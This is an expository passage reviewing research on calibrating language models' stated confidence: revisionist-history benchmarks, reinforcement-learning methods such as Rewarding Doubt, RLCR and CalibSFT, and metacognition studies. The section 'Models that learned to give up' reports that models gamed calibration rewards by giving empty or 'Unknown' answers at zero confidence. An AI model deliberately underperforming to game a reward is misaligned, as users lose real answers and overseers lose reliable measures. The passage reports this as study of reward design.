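Treating the question as open was usually a good answer for the inventions, but it would be a bad one where one side of the apparent dispute is propaganda. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or movement had promoted. Soviet officials, for example, concealed the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym or described it as a minor industrial accident.

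The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including plain questions, textbook passages and museum labels, and gave them to five medium-sized models. Three other language models judged whether each response was closer to the factual account. With neutral requests, the share of responses that failed this test ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. The judges then graded the failures. Models almost never endorsed the revisionist account outright. Much more often, they left out or softened the worst facts, or presented the two accounts as equally valid.

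Ortu and colleagues count that last response as a failure, which they call false balance. It made up 44.7% of Grok-3-mini's failures. A model that described everything as disputed would therefore do well in the inventions audit and badly here. To do well in both, a model has to judge how strong the evidence is on each side, as calibrated confidence also requires.

When models were explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the failure rate rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. This is a serious concern for anyone worried about propaganda, but it is little evidence of the models' confidence, because a model can write a persuasive defence of a claim it gives a 1% probability. Measuring confidence would require asking the model afterwards how likely the claim was to be true.

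Even some failures on neutral requests may come more from ignorance or ambiguity than from revisionism. One request asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. The model invented a dam failure that killed hundreds of people, rather than repeating the Soviet account. It should have asked which accident the user meant or said that it wasn't sure.

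The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the dataset. No professional historians took part, most sources are in English or come from Western scholarship, and seven countries account for 84% of the events. In a check on 30 responses, the majority view of the three judges matched that of five human raters 86% of the time. The models are fairly old and small, so the failure rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

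An older test, HiST-LLM, came closer to grading the evidence. In 2024, Hauser and colleagues used it to compare seven models with Seshat, a databank in which researchers record what scholars know about hundreds of past societies. The models had to say whether a society had a given feature, such as a type of institution. The four possible answers were present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, because Seshat separates what the evidence shows from what experts only infer. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 46%, where guessing would give 25%. That score is out of date, but the distinction is still useful, because a model that could tell direct evidence from inference would have a basis for being more confident in one claim than in another.

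Neither the inventions audit nor the Romanian study included the question of when the Second World War ended, although it would suit both methods. A good test would ask models this question in English, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, first without further detail and then with a country or a type of ending named. It would ask for a probability for each date and repeat every question. Without the added detail, the leading answer could reasonably differ between languages, since people in Moscow and London commemorate different days. Confidence that Japan signed the surrender on 2 September 1945 should be very high and the same in all four languages.

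## Experiments that train models to state calibrated confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, showed early on that a model can learn to state a useful confidence. As Damani and colleagues describe it, they trained GPT-3 to predict its confidence in an answer, with its measured accuracy as the target. If the model got 70% of some kind of question right, for instance, it learned to say 70% for questions of that kind. In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used P(True), in which a model judges its own answers. Both results suggested that a model has some information about which of its answers are right. Later researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning to try to bring that information out.

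### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, wanted to avoid prepared targets. Nobody can observe the probability that a model will get a particular question right, so every target is an estimate, and a model that learns to copy the estimates also learns their errors. Reinforcement learning needs only a mark of right or wrong for each answer. Their training repeats these steps:

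1. The model answers a question.
2. The researchers freeze the answer and treat it as part of the input.
3. The model states its confidence in the answer as a whole number from 0 to 10.
4. A program marks the answer against the key.
5. The model receives a logarithmic reward, and training adjusts only how it chooses the confidence number.

If $q$ is the stated number divided by ten, the reward is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Used alone, this reward would favour giving deliberately wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. Freezing the answer prevents this, because training never changes how the model answers.

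The logarithm is infinite at the ends of the scale, so the researchers count a stated 0 as 0.001 and a stated 10 as 0.999. A wrong answer then costs 2.3 at confidence 9 and 6.9 at confidence 10. Stating 10 pays better than stating 9 only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies:

$$p \ln\frac{0.999}{0.9} > (1-p)\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001}$$

This requires $p$ to be above about 97.8%. A model that maximized its expected reward would give a 10 both to a claim it was 98% sure of and to the claim that Paris is the capital of France. The scale is accurate enough for trivia but too coarse to identify what the proposal would call facts.

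The main experiment used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory. The table compares the result with those of other methods for getting confidence estimates from the same model.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number, without training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Answer probability | 0.316 | 0.780 | 59.6% |
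| Agreement among ten answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Separately trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more. Afterwards it used a much wider range of numbers, and its accuracy changed by no more than a hundredth of a point. The probe is a small separate network that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether the answer is right. The probe's ECE was slightly lower than the trained model's, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the trained model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model states its confidence in a few extra tokens, whereas checking agreement between answers requires generating ten of them.

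An answer counted as right if its word-overlap score with the reference answer was above 0.5, so some wrong dates would pass. For example, "3 September 1945" shares two of its three words with "2 September 1945" and scores 0.67. This probably had little effect on the totals, because trivia answers are often names. But a model trained with the same rule on historical dates would learn to be confident when it was only roughly right.

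Other models improved less evenly. ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for a newer Llama model, from 0.321 to 0.092 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, from 0.533 to 0.148 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 0.362 to 0.130 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AUROC rose to between 0.86 and 0.91 for all four. The smallest model had the highest AUROC but also the highest ECE, so it ranked its answers well by confidence, but its stated confidence still differed noticeably from its accuracy.

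Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested the Llama 3 model on multiple-choice questions it had not seen in training. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, ECE did not improve (0.282 before training, 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. The probe transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.210 on MedQA and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA. Some of what the model learned from trivia therefore carried over to other subjects, but its calibration was no longer near-perfect, as it had been on trivia.

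The study also used QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists. The model names all the answers it can think of and gives each one its own confidence. Training on these questions reduced ECE from 0.532 to 0.082, while accuracy stayed at about 25%. (The paper also gives 0.106 for what appears to be the same test, so the exact figure is uncertain.) A model trained only on single-answer trivia had an ECE of 0.178 on QAMPARI. These results are encouraging for longer replies, since a paragraph of history usually makes several claims that each need their own confidence.

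All these models have between 3 and 9 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones. They expect the method to work at larger scales but did not test this.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

Freezing the answer protects accuracy, but it prevents the model from getting better at answering while it learns to judge its own answers. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, trains both skills at once with a reward that combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier score for the stated confidence. The model writes out its reasoning, answers, analyzes where it might be wrong, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1.

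The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two different paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess or rely on memory. It was compared with a copy of the same model trained with a reward for correctness only.

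On ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both paragraphs present, the model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% correctly, and the model trained only for correctness answered 63.0% correctly. ECE was 0.03 for RLCR and 0.37 for correctness-only training, which had taught the model to claim near-certainty about almost everything. AUROC was 0.69 for RLCR and 0.50 for correctness-only training. The RLCR model's confidence therefore matched its accuracy on average, but it was only moderately good at telling which answers were wrong.

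Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The trained model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. Asking the correctness-only model, which had never lost reward for overconfidence, to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Across six unfamiliar sets of questions, RLCR averaged 56.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.21, while correctness-only training averaged 53.9% with an ECE of 0.46. ECE varied widely between the sets. On TriviaQA, where the model had to recall facts without being given any paragraphs, RLCR's ECE was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. On SimpleQA, whose questions are much more obscure, RLCR's ECE was 0.34, compared with 0.88.

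SimpleQA includes a question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, and it gave as one reason that the person was not well known in oceanography. Only the RLCR model's answer would have prompted a reader to check it.

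On CommonsenseQA, RLCR produced worse calibration than correctness-only training, with an ECE of 0.30 against 0.09. Both models got about 91% of the questions right, so the correctness-only model's constant near-certainty happened to be close to its accuracy. RLCR's error must have been mostly underconfidence, because a model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 9 points on average. Its confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.50 (chance level) for the correctness-only model.

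Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's opinions were consistent with each other. They sampled several replies to the same question and added up the confidence given to each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. A model would break this rule if it gave 70% to one birth year for Genghis Khan and, when asked again, 60% to another. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, though by less than with training for correctness alone.

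It isn't clear whether training the answer and the confidence together works better than training the confidence alone. Damani and colleagues started from the correctness-only model and rewarded only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the ECE was 0.08 and the AUROC was only 0.53. They suspect that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later compared RLCR with Rewarding Doubt on a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on mathematics, RLCR had the lower ECE on mathematics (0.145 against 0.169), but Rewarding Doubt had the lower ECE on other subjects (0.240 against 0.312). The two methods had almost the same accuracy.

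### From mathematics to recalled facts

Many of these experiments train on mathematics, where a program can mark numerical answers almost perfectly. This avoids the noisy answer keys that would distort a model's confidence. But a model has different reasons to doubt a proof than a remembered date, because it can recheck a calculation but not a date it never learned.

Damani and colleagues trained a second RLCR model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. It averaged 72.7% correct on three mathematics tests, with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for a model trained only for correctness. Its analyses were rather generic, so the researchers trained another version, first on 500 examples with analyses from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and then with RLCR. This version had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.78, up from 0.67.

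The better version, which was trained with the extra examples, averaged only 43.8% accuracy on other subjects, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without them. The researchers found that it often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space, apparently because every answer in training had been a number. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, which suggests that most of the drop came from a habit learned in training rather than from lost knowledge.

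Wu and colleagues began with a more direct approach, which they call behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a randomly chosen confidence threshold in each prompt and penalised wrong answers as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. The model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was. It declined too often when errors carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers when the prompt required certainty. Training on the penalties was not enough for this small model, just as announcing them had not been enough for the leading models on SimpleQA.

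They then had the model state its confidence and trained it with essentially the RLCR reward, again on mathematics problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model got 39.5% right, slightly more than the 36.1% it reached with correctness-only training. AUROC rose to 0.902, compared with 0.715 for the original model and 0.706 for GPT-5. ECE, in a smoothed version that doesn't depend on bins, fell from 0.632 to 0.177, while GPT-5's was 0.160. The small model therefore separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the much stronger GPT-5 did, but it was not better calibrated. The researchers asked GPT-5 for its confidence without giving it any special training, and all these figures are approximate because the test had only 100 problems.

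Wu and colleagues also tried to get a separate confidence for each step of a solution, although they graded only the final answer. In one version, they multiplied the step confidences to get the confidence of the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% then give about 11%, so a wrong solution can receive suitably low confidence overall while every step looks fairly safe. In another version, they used the lowest step confidence, so the model had to give at least one step a low confidence for the overall confidence to be low. With GPT-5 judging each step, the minimum gave an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the product and 0.617 for the untrained model. A history answer containing several dates would raise the same problem, but the study did not test one.

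The table gives the results on mathematics. "Before" refers to the model at the start of training.

| Method and model | Test | Accuracy after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B (Damani and colleagues) | Three mathematics sets | 72.7% | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| The same with extra examples first | Three mathematics sets | 72.2% | 0.39 → 0.08 | 0.56 → 0.78 |
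| Behaviourally calibrated, Qwen3 4B (Wu and colleagues) | BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.63 → 0.18 (smoothed) | 0.72 → 0.90 |
| The same | AIME 2024 | 75.5% | 0.33 → 0.03 (smoothed) | 0.79 → 0.96 |
| RLCR, Qwen3 8B (Wang and colleagues) | Eight mathematics sets | 65.3% | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.82 |

The next table covers recalled facts.

| Method and model | Trained on | Test | Accuracy after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
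|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B (Bani-Harouni and colleagues) | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 63% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B (Damani and colleagues) | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| The same | HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| The same | Mathematics | TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 → 0.10 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| The same | Mathematics | SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
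| Behaviourally calibrated, Qwen3 4B (Wu and colleagues) | Mathematics | SimpleQA | 6% | 0.82 → 0.46 (smoothed) | 0.56 → 0.70 |

Only the Rewarding Doubt model was trained on the kind of questions it was tested on, and it has the best result by a wide margin. The others transferred reasonably well to TriviaQA, where they answered more than half of the questions correctly, and much less well to SimpleQA. The RLCR model did better on recall after training on HotpotQA than after training on mathematics. HotpotQA is closer to the task because some of its questions could only be answered from memory.

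Wu and colleagues conclude from their SimpleQA result that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The AUROC gives this some support, because the model had learned to rank its better guesses above its worse ones. The calibration error (ECE) of 0.46 does not support it. The model got only 6% of its answers right, so almost all of that error must be overconfidence, and its stated confidence must have averaged roughly 50%. A reader would have trusted it far too much. The paper describes the error as comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, two large models of 2025. It was about the same as Gemini's 0.451 but clearly worse than Grok's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098.

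Wu and colleagues also tested confidence taken from the critic, a second network that their training method uses to predict how much reward the model will get. On the mathematics benchmark BeyondAIME, the critic had the lowest calibration error in the study, 0.061. On SimpleQA its error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for the model's stated confidence, although the critic's AUROC was slightly higher. The probe in Rewarding Doubt was also very well calibrated on familiar questions but poorly calibrated on others. Low calibration error on the training subject is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on other questions.

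### Models that learned to give up

The theory predicts that some rewards will train a model to answer badly. Damani and colleagues confirmed this for the simplest case. When they rewarded a model only for its Brier score and let training change the whole reply, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Accuracy fell to zero, while both ECE and the Brier score became perfect.

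Adding a reward for correctness helps, but in theory a model can still game the logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues observed this in an artificial task where the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution and could decline to answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score declined almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score kept answering and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version was nearly as accurate as the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%) and had an ECE of 0.07.

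Tan and colleagues then found gaming on standard datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under different rewards and sorted the questions by difficulty. The table shows accuracy after training. The first three columns come from a version of HotpotQA with two of the supporting paragraphs removed at random, and the other two from sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
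|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus weakened logarithmic | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 53.3% |
| The safe scheme with unlimited penalty | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
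| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The losses on HotpotQA closely follow the theory. The logarithmic reward makes giving up score higher than trying on more questions than the doubled Brier penalty does, and it led the model to lose more right answers. The losses were also proportionally larger on harder questions. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Towards the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

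An incentive to cheat didn't always produce cheating. On the hard BigMath problems, the model had only about a one-in-three chance of being right, so in theory it should have given up under both rewards. It lost almost nothing with the doubled Brier penalty and about five points with the logarithmic one. BigMath also contains many problems that the model nearly always solves, so perhaps it earned enough reward by always trying that it never learned to give up. On DeepMath, where its chance of being right was close to 50% even on the easiest group of problems, the model gave up completely. Damani and colleagues had suggested that gaming depends on the data and the size of the model, and these results are consistent with the part about data. A developer who tested a faulty reward on only one dataset could easily conclude that it was harmless.

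Two simple remedies worked. One added an ordinary Brier score to a one-point reward for correctness, which kept accuracy within about two points of correctness-only training in every column of the table. The other reduced the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its strength. But training can still go badly when the reward gives the model no reason to answer badly. The scheme with the unlimited penalty meets that condition, and training with it still lowered accuracy by 20 points on the easy DeepMath problems.

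Tan and colleagues also tested whether a reward can push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and found that it generally does, in the direction theory predicts. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and those trained with rewards that punish overconfidence more heavily stated lower confidence. One Qwen model was an exception on DeepMath, which the researchers attribute to the model's many badly formatted replies.

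### Confidence that stays on a few high values

Even with a safe reward, a model can learn only about the confidence levels it tries. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three untrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. All three models almost always stated one of a few high confidence levels, even when their answers were wrong. Fewer than 5% of their replies had a confidence below 50%.

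They then trained one of the models, Qwen3 8B, with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't improve, and the model kept using only a few confidence values for each question. It had moved its usual values closer to its average accuracy without learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The other confidence rewards they tried had the same problem.

The cause is that reinforcement learning works by trial. The model produces a batch of replies, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence level $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all the levels. The push that training gives to level $i$ is:

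$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

In a made-up example, an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 replies and 30% in the other. The expected Brier penalty is about 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. The strength of the push towards 30% is the probability that the model states 30%, multiplied by the gap between that number's penalty and the average penalty of about 0.63. This gives only 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, some 25 times as strong. In a batch of 32 replies, there is also about a 72% chance that none states 30%, in which case the batch provides no information about the penalty for stating it.

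After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on an easier set called Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The released models showed the same hard-easy effect on LifeEval, and here it persisted after training with a proper scoring rule. This outcome isn't inevitable, since RLCR's original Qwen model learned to use the full range of numbers on HotpotQA. However, that model began as a base model, whereas many assistants start with a stronger tendency to sound sure.

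Wang and colleagues propose changing the habit before reinforcement learning begins. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 replies to each training question and finds the share $s$ that are right. It then replaces the confidence in each reply with a target:

$$0.5\,s + 0.5\,z$$

where $z$ is 1 if that reply is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, $s$ is 0.6, so right replies get a target of 80% and wrong ones get 30%. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the success rate, and the gap between 80% and 30% teaches the model to tell its good replies from its bad ones.

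Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 replies are correct or all are wrong, which puts 61% of the confidence targets at exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore train on an equal number of replies for each target value, so that training covers the whole scale. They also train the model to copy reasoning only from correct replies, and use wrong replies only to teach it low confidence.

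CalibSFT on its own reduced ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on mathematics and from 0.469 to 0.255 on other subjects. On those other subjects, however, AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence was lower overall but slightly worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT corrected this. Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.824 to 0.863. With Rewarding Doubt, it lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.143 on mathematics and from 0.240 to 0.189 on other subjects. CalibSFT lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five training methods in the study, and average accuracy rose by a little over one point.

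A finer confidence scale reduced error on mathematics only after CalibSFT had trained the model to use it. Without CalibSFT, RLCR had an ECE of 0.141 with either 21 or 101 confidence levels. With CalibSFT, the ECE was 0.121 with 21 levels and 0.086 with 101. On other subjects, a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 9 gave the lowest error, 0.167. These experiments don't test whether a model can distinguish 99% from 99.9% confidence, because even the 101-level scale has nothing between 99% and 100%.

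The figures for other subjects mix tests of recall with tests of reading and reasoning, so they are weak evidence about stored claims alone. Wang and colleagues give one separate result for a small Gemma model on NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions. CalibSFT reduced RLCR's ECE there from 0.383 to 0.228, which means the model's confidence came closer to its accuracy. AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.771, so the model was barely better at picking out its own mistakes.

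## What trained confidence is based on

Training can calibrate a model's confidence without teaching the model to recognise its own mistakes. The model can reduce its calibration error by stating less confidence on subjects where it often fails, or on questions where its answers vary. These adjustments are useful, but they don't help the model detect a wrong date that it has firmly learned if nothing in the question suggests a difficult subject.

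### Predicting accuracy before answering

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from this kind of training in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, where metacognition means knowing what one knows. They trained ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from academic exams, medical exams and arithmetic, and each had four or ten options. The models made their predictions before answering, so they couldn't check an answer they had already written.

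The study compares two quantities for each question. A model's accuracy is the probability it gives to the right option. The researchers calculate its output consistency from the probabilities of all the options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. The entropy, $H$, is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln M$, when all the options are equally probable. Consistency therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and the formula does not use the right answer.

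Before training, the researchers asked each model to give its confidence as a percentage. These percentages barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). The researchers then added a small set of trainable parameters to a copy of each model, and a probe that converts the model's internal activity into a number between 0 and 1. They trained both to bring that number close to the model's accuracy. On topics left out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73, and it rose for every model on every set of questions.

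The paper acknowledges that some of that increase may come from replacing a written percentage with a probe. The researchers also made the task awkward for the untrained models by giving them plain text without the usual chat format and allowing only five tokens for the reply. The newer models in Meyer and colleagues' trivia study did far better without special training, so 0.04 is not typical of stated confidence.

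### Questions that a model reliably gets wrong

A correlation of 0.73 still allows a model to be confident on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the ten models, was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics, such as ophthalmology. Its confidence correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy and at 0.94 with its output consistency. Plotted against accuracy, its confidence formed a U shape. It was high on questions the model nearly always got right, lower on those where its answers were divided, and high again on many that it nearly always got wrong.

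An invented example shows how this can happen. A question asks for the year of a minor battle and offers four options. The model gives 95% of its probability to a wrong year and divides the other 5% equally among the remaining three, one of which is right. Its accuracy is about 1.7%. Its output consistency is:

$$1 - \frac{0.95\ln\frac{1}{0.95} + 0.05\ln 60}{\ln 4} = 1 - \frac{0.253}{1.386} \approx 0.82$$

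If the 95% had been on the right year, consistency would also have been 0.82. The table gives more cases, where one option gets the largest share and the other three split the rest equally.

| Probability of the favourite | Is the favourite right? | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 95% | 0.82 |
| 60% | Yes | 60% | 0.20 |
| 25% (no favourite) | – | 25% | 0 |
| 60% | No | 13% | 0.20 |
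| 95% | No | 2% | 0.82 |

Accuracy falls steadily down the table, while consistency falls and then rises. A confidence score that depends only on consistency must be the same for the first and last rows.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and puts 95% on one option each time. That option is right on 90 questions, and on the other 10 the model gives the right option only 1.7%. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.017, or about 86%. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it minimizes squared error by stating 86% confidence on every question. This confidence is perfectly calibrated across the 100 questions. But the battle question is one of the 10, so the model states 86% confidence when its chance of being right is below 2%, and a user who checks only low-confidence answers will miss the error.

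Qwen's trained confidence also never fell below 25%, the success rate of a random guess, although its accuracy was below 25% on many questions. This is partly to be expected, because to predict an accuracy of 2%, a model would need evidence that its favourite option is worse than a random pick, and with that evidence it could usually do better by choosing another option.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

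In arithmetic, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The model was trained on eight kinds of problem and tested on a ninth, multiplication by a single digit. The table shows the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, averaged over models, so a positive number means that confidence was more closely related to accuracy.

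| Trained on | Tested on | Probe at the end of the network | Probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic or medical exams | Other topics from the same exams | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | Another kind of sum | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical exams | −0.14 | −0.07 |

The last column shows the results when Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. They moved it because a model computes its answer probabilities at the very end, so a probe there might pick up consistency simply because it is close to the output. Overall correlation with accuracy dropped from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence on the exams was still closer to consistency. The advantage for accuracy in arithmetic almost disappeared, whereas it should have grown if the probe had picked up consistency only because it was near the output.

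The researchers attribute the difference between arithmetic and the exams to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. They measured how similar 38,581 test questions were to their nearest neighbours in the training data. Confidence was closer to accuracy for questions with near neighbours and closer to consistency for the rest. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Similarity may not be the whole explanation, because arithmetic was the only subject in which the held-out test closely resembled the training set, and it differs from medicine in many other ways.

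However, the order in which the models learned supports it. Early in training, their confidence followed consistency. On the exams, they later learned their accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but their confidence on new topics stayed closer to consistency than to accuracy.

Yax and colleagues call reliance on consistency first-person metacognition, because the model uses information about its own internal state. That information exists for every question, so the skill transfers. They call the other skill third-person metacognition, comparing it to the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model take many tests and remembers where it did badly.

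Third-person knowledge can reduce a model's confidence in its firm errors, though it doesn't identify them. Suppose that in the invented example, 20 of the 100 questions are about minor medieval battles and all ten errors are among them. A model that had learned its record on battles would state about 48% for each of those 20 questions and 95% for the other 80. It still couldn't identify the wrong dates, but the user would know to check the ones for battles. The results suggest that a model would learn this only from training questions very similar to those about the battles, and a developer can't supply such questions for every topic in history.

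The researchers conclude that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes very consistently, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They note that people may work similarly. In a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, people's confidence in what they saw reflected the consistency of their judgements more than their accuracy. They also argue, informally, that no finite system can contain a complete description of its own limits. That may be true, but calibration doesn't require a complete description, and rough success rates for a few thousand topics would help a great deal.

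These experiments tested only small models, compressed to save memory. The models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so the study can't show whether a model would detect a wrong date if it first recalled related facts or checked for contradictions. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so a working system would also need to run the original model.

The results fit the weaker calibration of Rewarding Doubt and RLCR on unfamiliar questions, although those experiments were not designed to separate accuracy from consistency. In a small study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence identified errors better than agreement across repeats did, which is weak evidence that confidence can reflect more than consistency.

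### Evidence of an internal signal

Reading out consistency is still a real ability, because the model must have some internal record of its own uncertainty and use it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested for this without asking models how confident they were, because a model can copy how people write about being sure or unsure. The test is based on research with animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

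In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate. It has already seen how well the teammate did on other questions, and it aims to maximise the team's correct answers. If the model and the teammate are each right half the time, delegating at random gives the team 50%. A model that knew exactly which questions it would get right could answer those and delegate the others, and the team would score 75%.

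Ackerman ran the game with 17 models from 2024 and 2025, using questions on science and general facts. Ackerman compared each choice with the model's result on the same question in an earlier test, adjusting for surface features such as topic, answer type and question length, since a model could delegate long questions without using any internal signal. After adjustment, the highest correlation between delegating and having been wrong was 0.3. For models whose answer probabilities are available, delegation was more closely related to the entropy of those probabilities, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

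Surface features often influenced the choice as much as this internal uncertainty did. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Almost 30% of the features that significantly affected delegation did so in the wrong direction. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above that of its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, which suggests that habits from post-training can outweigh a model's internal uncertainty.

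A model's ability to judge its confidence may also be separate from its ability to predict its own answers. In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose a different one. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. The models that did well at this were not the ones that delegated well.

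*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) examined one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had it state its confidence in one run and answer the question in another, then compared the stated confidence with how uncertain the model had been between the answer options. The two were related even in the base model. Post-training strengthened the relation, and training on the confidence task strengthened it further. Training on a version of the Delegate Game, where the only labels were "answer" and "delegate", also improved the stated confidence, which suggests that both tasks use the same internal information.

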